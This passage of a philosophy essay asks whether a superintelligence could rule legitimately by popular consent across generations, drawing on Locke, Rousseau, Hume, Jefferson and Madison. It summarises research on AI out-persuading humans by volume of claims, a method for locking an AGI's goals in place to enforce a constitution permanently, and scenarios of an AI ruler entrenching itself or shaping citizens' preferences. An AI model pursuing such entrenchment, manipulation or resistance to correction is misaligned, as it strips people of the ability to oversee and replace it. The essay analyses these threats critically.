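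The same passages answer Grotius's comparison of a king to a child's guardian. A superintelligence would not turn competent adults into children. Even if it did, the comparison would not give the system a lawmaker's power, because Locke denies in section 65 that parents can make permanent laws for their children or enforce their rules with death.

A defender could reply that people's competence depends on the laws they live under. If a superintelligence wrote laws that no adult could understand, citizens would be in much the same position as children. Locke says in section 58 that whoever understands for a child "must will for him too", so one might conclude that such citizens would also need a guardian.

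Locke's text gives more support to the opposite conclusion, that a ruler could not gain a guardian's power over competent adults by writing laws they could not understand. He says in section 57 that nobody can be under a law that is not promulgated, or made known, to him. He is writing about the law of nature, which people know by reason, but in section 59 he extends his account of freedom to civil laws. By this reasoning, if competent adults could not understand a law, the fault would lie with the law.

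### Persuading without convincing

In case 1 the people keep their right to vote, but the vote may mean little if the drafter is far more able than they are. Rousseau's lawgiver has the same problem. In book II, chapter 7, Rousseau says that wise men who speak to ordinary people in their own way rather than the people's cannot make themselves understood, and that many ideas cannot be put into popular language. A new people also lacks the public spirit that would make it want good laws, because that spirit comes from living under such laws.

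The lawgiver cannot use force, and argument will not work, so he must persuade "without convincing". Rousseau says founders have therefore always credited the gods with their own wisdom, so that people would accept the laws freely. He quotes Machiavelli, who thought every extraordinary lawgiver had done this because people would not otherwise have accepted his laws.

Rousseau lets the lawgiver attribute his laws to the gods, which is hard to reconcile with Rousseau's claim that only a free vote can show that a draft agrees with the general will. If people approve a draft because they think a god wrote it, their vote mostly shows that they revere the god. Rousseau answers that anyone can carve stone tablets or train a bird to whisper in his ear, but only wisdom can create laws that endure, as Jewish and Islamic law have. But this test takes centuries, so it would not help people decide how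 to vote.

Rousseau's excuse for the lawgiver's reliance on awe applies only to a people at its beginning. A country with schools, newspapers and two centuries of elections already has citizens who can follow arguments about the public good, so a superintelligence that drafted its laws would not have that excuse.

### An experiment on AI persuasion

AI systems can already persuade people very effectively without invoking gods. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments involving 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system that was trying to persuade them, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI.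 A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

Compared with the control group, ordinary members of the public moved the people they talked to 4.7 points towards the position. Professional canvassers moved people 6.9 points, top performers in a persuasion tournament 7.2, and elite debaters, who included four world champions, 8.3. The AI systems moved people about 13 points. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent across the groups of human persuaders.

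In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

The AI systems seem to have done better mainly because they said more. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to roughly human length and speed, they made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

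A group's total number of claims predicted its persuasiveness better than its number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims participants heard also had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had made things up. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that AI was more persuasive, because the researchers compared only 13 groups of persuaders, and limiting the AI's replies changed several things at once.

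The AI's persuasion resembles what Rousseau called persuading without convincing, except that the AI offered factual claims instead of appealing to divine authority. Some of its claims were true and may have left people better informed. But if people cannot tell the true claims from the false ones, their agreement is poor evidence that a proposal is good.

A system that campaigned for its own drafts might therefore win approval for bad laws. A superintelligence would probably be more persuasive than the models in these experiments. But the participants were paid to talk to one stranger who argued for one side, while voters in a referendum can hear several sides.

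When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9. Given these findings, a people could limit how much the drafter may say to voters and hold the vote several months after its campaign ends. These rules might fail if the system talked to citizens every day, which the researchers did not test, or found a way to persuade people that did not depend on the number of its claims.

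### Laws whose reasons people cannot follow

Even if the system only publishes its drafts and does not campaign for them, voters may be unable to follow the reasons behind them. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that people accept an authority as rightful partly because it gives them reasons they can understand and evaluate. On this view, opacity makes an authority less legitimate even if its decisions are accurate, unless people have credible substitutes for the reasons.

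The argument is partly about what leads people to believe an authority is rightful, whereas Rousseau asks whether it is rightful. But his voters also need reasons, because he asks them to judge whether a proposal agrees with the general will, and they can hardly do that if they have no idea why anyone would adopt it.

One reply is that citizens already vote on drafts written by experts. Few people read the whole text of a treaty or a pension reform before a referendum. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) says that ordinary people often do not know when an American agency has proposed a rule that affects them, and could not understand the rule if they did. If voters had to understand every detail, many existing referendums would be meaningless too.

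The reply works when voters can rely on someone else to check the draft. If a government proposes a pension reform, economists working for unions and opposition parties can study it, and they have good reason to look for mistakes. A voter who cannot do the calculations can still find out who objects and why. If a superintelligence wrote the draft, perhaps nobody could check it.

*Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) draws a similar contrast between bureaucracies and the AI that cities use today. Bureaucratic decisions are complex, but people can understand them and so have some chance of getting unfair ones corrected. Even experts have difficulty understanding the AI systems, in part because private companies keep them secret. A law could end the secrecy, but Rost's point about reasoning that no human can follow would still apply to a superintelligence.

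The reply also works for drafts that are hard to devise but easy to check. A superintelligence might find a railway timetable that gave every village a train each half hour without new track. Human planners might never have found it, but they could check whether any two trains would collide. Voters could then approve it as sensibly as one a person had written. They would find it much harder to judge a tax code whose benefits depended on a thirty-year forecast. They could adopt it for a trial period, but some of its harms might appear only after the trial ended.

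AI could also help people understand drafts. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes a system that explains draft rules in ordinary language, so that citizens know what they are agreeing to or contesting. This would help when technical language is the main obstacle. It would also help people see when they had no relevant objection, which would be dangerous if the same AI had drafted the rule. An independent system would be safer, but if the real reasons for the rule were beyond human understanding, it would face much the same problem that Grace raised about missing details.

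If people approve a law that nobody they trust can check or explain, they have followed Rousseau's procedure, but their vote gives little assurance that the law agrees with the general will. They can protect themselves by rejecting such drafts and asking for simpler ones, though this would sometimes mean rejecting a better law. On Rousseau's principles, they are entitled to make that choice, and the superintelligence may not enact the rejected law on the ground that its judgment is better.

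## Whether one generation can authorize a ruler for the next

The adults who vote to appoint a superintelligence will die, but the system may go on ruling. Within about a century, it would govern nobody who had voted for it. Locke and Rousseau both held that parents cannot give away their children's freedom, even if they could give away their own.

### What parents can give away

In section 116 of the *Second Treatise*, Locke says that a man must keep his own promises but "cannot, by any compact whatsoever, bind his children or posterity". A grown son is as free as his father was, so the father can no more give away the son's liberty than a stranger's. In section 118, Locke argues that a child born in France to English parents is the subject of neither king. The father has authority over the child until he grows up, and then the child may choose which country to join.

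Some of Locke's opponents argued that everyone is born under some government, so nobody is free to start a new one. Locke replies in section 113 that if even one man born a subject was free to found a lawful monarchy, everyone else born a subject is equally free. The same applies to a generation that replaces its parliament with a superintelligence. If that generation may set aside the government its ancestors set up, its children are equally free to replace the superintelligence.

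Rousseau makes a similar point against Grotius in book I, chapter 4 of *The Social Contract*. Even if a man could give or sell himself, Rousseau says, he could not do the same with his children, because their liberty belongs to them. While they are young, he may accept terms on their behalf for their preservation and well-being, but he may not hand them over irrevocably and without conditions. An arbitrary government would therefore be legitimate only if every generation could accept or reject it, and Rousseau adds that such a government would no longer be arbitrary.

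Suppose every adult in a small country studies the question for years and agrees to submit permanently to a superintelligence. Without the premise that God owns everyone, Locke's limit on arbitrary power does not clearly forbid this. But the agreement covers only the people who made it. When the first of their children comes of age, the country has an adult who has not agreed to the superintelligence's rule.

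### Staying as a form of consent

Locke still has to explain why grown children must obey the government already in place. Part of his answer is that a father can't bind his son, but he can leave him a house on the condition that its owner submits to the country's government. In section 73, Locke calls accepting such an inheritance "a voluntary submission". He adds in section 117 that because children come of age one at a time, nobody notices them consenting, and people wrongly conclude that they were subjects from birth.

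Those who inherit nothing may consent tacitly. In section 119, Locke says that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or merely travels on its highways must obey its laws for as long as he does so. Someone who has consented only tacitly may sell his land and leave, either to join another commonwealth or to help found one in a place that nobody owns (section 121). But a person who has expressly agreed to become a member is bound for life, unless the government dissolves or a public act ends his membership.

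Oddly, this means that a woman who swore allegiance to her country before the referendum could not leave when the superintelligence took over, but her son, who never swore allegiance, could sell the house he inherited from her and leave.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), denies that people consent to a government merely by staying in its country. A poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no free choice to leave. Hume compares him to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and would drown if he left. Remaining on board does not show that the man freely consents to the captain's rule. Hume also argues that people can consent only if they think they have a choice. Most people believe they owe allegiance by birth, and ask no more about its origin than about the cause of gravity. For Hume, the truest tacit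 consent is that of a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws.

A defender of Locke could reply that a resident who takes a country's benefits, and could reasonably leave, owes it obedience whether or not he feels he has chosen. That seems fair to a banker with a passport and savings abroad, but it is much less fair to Hume's peasant. Fourteen years after Hume, Rousseau made a similar point in book IV, chapter 2 of The Social Contract. He treats residence as consent only in a free state, because elsewhere a man's family, his property or the lack of a refuge may keep him there against his will.

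### When there is nowhere to go

Locke's account depends on people having somewhere else to go. In section 115, he says that people used to leave and found new commonwealths as long as "there was room enough". If one superintelligence governed the whole world, a young woman who rejected its rule could sell her flat but would find the same ruler wherever she went. The result would be much the same if every country had its own superintelligence and no way to remove it, although she could at least choose among them.

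If people cannot leave, very little of tacit consent remains. They would still have to keep their promises and leave their neighbours' goods alone, because for Locke those duties don't come from government. But using the roads would no longer show that they had agreed to the system's taxes or building code. Nor could the system make food and medicine depend on submission and then call the submission voluntary. Locke says in section 42 of his *First Treatise* that nobody may use another person's need to force him to become a vassal.

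A people could try to keep a way out by leaving some territory outside the system's control. The territory would need farmland, doctors and its own power supply, since sending those who refused the system's rule to a barren island would be like making them leap into the sea from Hume's ship. It would also need protection from the system, because if the system could take the territory back at any time, people could live there only with its permission.

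A way out may also be of little use to people who have never imagined using it. In section 75, Locke says that fathers in early times became rulers by a "scarce avoidable consent", because their children had always brought their quarrels to them and had no wish to stop as adults. Locke counts this as consent. Children who had brought every question to a superintelligence since they could talk might accept its rule just as easily. Rousseau would have been more suspicious, since he writes in book I, chapter 2 that slaves lose "even the desire of escaping". A generation's approval is better evidence of consent if its members grew up hearing arguments against the system and seeing people manage without it.

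### Jefferson's nineteen years

Locke asks each person to consent on coming of age. Thomas Jefferson asked instead how long a whole generation's decisions can last. In the *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* of 6 September 1789, he starts from the principle that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a right to use something and enjoy what it produces without owning it. Jefferson argues that a man can't burden his land with debts that outlive him, because he could then spend several generations' income during his own life. A society has only the combined rights of its members, so it can't do this either.

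Jefferson first imagines a generation whose members are all born on the same day, come of age together at 21 and die together 34 years later. At 21 they may borrow for 34 years, at 22 for 33, and at 54 for only one. In a real society people die and come of age every day, so he looks for the point at which most of the adults who made a decision will be dead. He takes a table of 23,994 deaths compiled by the French naturalist Buffon, and supposes a society in which 23,994 people are born each year and live to the ages it records:

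- The society always has 617,703 members, of whom 348,417 are over 21.
- Each year, 10,675 people reach the age of 21.
- Half of the adults alive on any given day will be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounds to 19 years.

Jefferson reasons that, in a society of constant size, half the adults 19 years after a decision were too young to take part in it. He concludes that not even the whole nation assembled can validly extend a debt beyond 19 years. He says the same of constitutions and laws, and calls enforcing one for longer "an act of force and not of right". He also applies the principle to hereditary offices and authorities. By his reasoning, even a unanimous referendum could not appoint a superintelligence for ever.

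The figure of 19 years depends on how long people lived in the eighteenth century. In a stable population where everyone came of age at 18 and died at 80, half the adults would be dead after 31 years. If the superintelligence's medicine let everyone live to 200, half would be dead after 91 years. If nobody died, the grant would never lapse, even if adults born after the vote came to outnumber the voters. It would make more sense to count how many living adults have had a chance to vote on the grant, and to hold a new vote before the adults who haven't had that chance become a majority.

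Even this version would conflict with Locke's claim that every grown child is free, because someone who turned 21 the day after the vote might wait nearly two decades to vote. Jefferson relies on the majority's right to decide for everyone, so he has to explain why that right extends to people who came of age later.

### Madison's reply

James Madison, then a member of Congress, answered on 4 February 1790 in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He agrees that the living have a claim to the earth, but only in its natural state. The dead have drained marshes and built harbours, and these improvements "form a charge against the living" who benefit from them. Some debts pay for things that later generations need, such as defeating an invader. He thinks the living may fairly inherit such debts if they do not exceed what the dead provided.

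He also thinks regular expiry would be dangerous. If a constitution lapsed on a fixed date, it would lose the respect people give to old institutions, factions would form around each revision, and the country might be left with no government. If ordinary laws lapsed too, most property rights would end with them. People would fight over what should replace the old rules, and as the date approached, property would lose value and fewer people would work steadily for a future they couldn't predict.

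Madison's remedy is to infer tacit assent wherever no "positive dissent" appears. He argues that majority rule would fail without tacit assent, because the rule that a majority may decide for everyone rests on an original agreement by all. Each person who came of age would have to accept that rule expressly, or the society would have to pass all its laws again unanimously.

This shows that societies need some way to count newcomers as members, but not that every inherited arrangement deserves their assent. Madison himself hoped that Jefferson's principle would restrain the living from burdening their successors.

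### A grant that people have to renew

Suppose a country appoints a superintelligence as its lawmaker for fifteen years, after which its authority ends unless voters renew it. Jefferson considered the objection that laws don't need end dates because the living can repeal any law they dislike. He answered that the power to repeal a law is no substitute for an end date, because the people cannot assemble themselves, factions capture their councils and bribery corrupts them. A ruler that controlled the legislative timetable could obstruct repeal more easily than any faction. If its authority expires automatically, its supporters must win a vote to keep it in power, so its opponents don't have to force a vote to remove it.

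Madison's worry about a gap in government would be serious here. If the system ran the ambulances, people could die within hours of its authority ending. But the country could keep the system's existing laws in force while ending its power to make new ones, and an elected body could take over until voters decided what to do next. This would protect people's titles to their houses and still let a new generation refuse the ruler.

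Madison's argument about improvements also has limits. If the system built sea walls and wiped out malaria, the next generation might have to maintain the walls and pay off the bonds that financed them. It would not have to accept the builder as its lawmaker, any more than people who inherit a mortgage must let the bank choose their children's school. Madison's own test compares what people owe with what they received, and nobody could measure a duty to obey forever against the cost of a sea wall.

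Tacit assent would not be enough to renew the system's authority. If the system kept its authority whenever too few people objected, it would have the same reason to keep people quiet that Rousseau's prince has to prevent assemblies.

### Whether a grant could outlast everyone who made it

Human rulers have never been able to make their arrangements permanent, partly because their successors came to want other things. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could change this. AGI here means AI able to do roughly any intellectual work that people can do. The essay describes how a dominant power could preserve a constitution indefinitely:

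1. It builds an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI the means of enforcement, for instance by making all military and police robots obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident or attack destroys them all.
4. It reloads the original from time to time to check that later versions still have the same goal.

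MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them what the American constitution means. Jefferson denied that the dead have any power over the earth, but this arrangement would give them a way to enforce their wishes on the living.

Forethought's essay also describes ways values could last without such a constitution. Rulers might stop dying, or might design the preferences of the people who came after them. A dictator who designed his subjects' preferences would not need to watch them, because they would never want to rebel. Winning a renewal vote would also prove nothing, because the ruler would in effect have chosen the result.

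*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse, suggests that advanced AI could also enforce agreements even after every party had come to regret them. Rousseau thought a people always had the right to repeal its laws. On his view, such an agreement would take away a people's ability to do so, but would not give anyone the right to hold them to its terms.

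All this assumes that someone can give an AI a precise goal and be sure the AI will keep it. The essay on path-dependence also assumes that one power, or a stable balance of powers, will keep outsiders from interfering, and MacAskill says he is not confident that these developments will happen. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how the United States could promise not to misuse advanced AI, is more doubtful, noting that steering AI behaviour is already difficult and that making that behaviour persist while AI systems develop their own successors would presumably be harder.

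Locking a system's goals is also risky. According to *Demonstrating Restraint*, people often see the ability to modify an AI's goals as necessary for preventing accidents, and a permanent guarantee would probably mean suppressing that ability. A generation that locked in a good constitution would also lock in its mistakes. Later generations living under it would be best placed to discover those mistakes but could no longer correct them. The same technology could also preserve a malicious constitution.

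A system could become permanent without anyone locking its goals. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) predicts that institutions preoccupied with immediate crises will lose their long-term planners, and that once skill falls below a certain level, rebuilding it would cost more than the institutions were willing to spend. This is a forecast about institutions that do not exist yet, but it assumes much less about the technology, because it only requires people to stop practising the skill.

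Designers could instead plan for change. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes repeated rounds in which the public helps revise an AI system's constitution, the written principles it is meant to follow. That would give later generations a say in how the system behaved, but they would also need a say in whether it ruled them at all.

### The reply that every constitution is inherited

Defenders of a permanent grant of authority can point out that no living American voted to ratify the constitution of 1787. If a superintelligence has no authority over people who never voted for it, hardly any government seems to have authority over anyone.

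Hume thought so many governments began in conquest or usurpation that consent could not be the usual basis of authority. He held that people obey because society could not survive otherwise, and that in time they come to regard an established ruler as lawful. This could give a superintelligence a claim to the obedience of the founders' grandchildren, but the claim would come from its usefulness and their habits, not from the founders' vote. Hume also gives a reason not to install such a ruler. Human generations overlap, he says, unlike those of silkworms, so the young should mostly follow the constitution they find, and "violent innovations" are dangerous even when a legislature attempts them.

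A defender of consent can reply that a people can amend the constitution it inherits, and that each new generation supplies the judges, soldiers and clerks who carry it out. If most of them quit, the constitution would stop working. Their cooperation is weak evidence of consent, since many of them just need a salary, but a ruler who depends on it has to keep some of their goodwill. A superintelligence that enforced its own laws with machines could rule without the cooperation of the young.

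The reply does count against some existing constitutions, because Jefferson's objection also applies to any rule that even a large majority of the living cannot change. That is a reason to make such rules easier to amend, but it hardly justifies adding a ruler that nobody can change.

### Cases 3, 4 and 5

In case 3, a referendum appoints the system for a fixed term and the people can remove it. Children cause no special difficulty if the term is short, because those who come of age during it can vote at the end. If the term were sixty years, some of them would wait decades for that vote. Even a short term would not protect the next generation if the system could use it to entrench itself. Forethought's essay describes a government that uses ten secure years to secure another twenty, then uses those twenty to secure forty more.

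Case 4 is harder, because the grant is permanent and the people can remove the system only for breaking its terms. Locke seems to allow such a grant to outlast its founders. Each child consents on coming of age and takes the government as he finds it, including the rule in section 243 that a people cannot take back a perpetual grant while its rulers behave well. But this works only if the child could have refused. Where leaving is impossible or ruinously expensive, his staying does not show consent, and the grant needs a fresh vote. Rousseau would require regular votes even where people can leave, so that each generation could reject the system even if it had done nothing wrong.

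In case 5, nobody can in fact remove the system. Its founders might say they knowingly accepted this, but their children could not have accepted it and would have no way to refuse. Open borders would help those who left, if other countries remained free, but a people cannot reject its government by emigrating one family at a time. The founders would have bound the descendants who stayed, which both Locke and Rousseau say no parent has the right to do. Even if every adult had voted for the system, it would have a right to rule by consent only over those voters.
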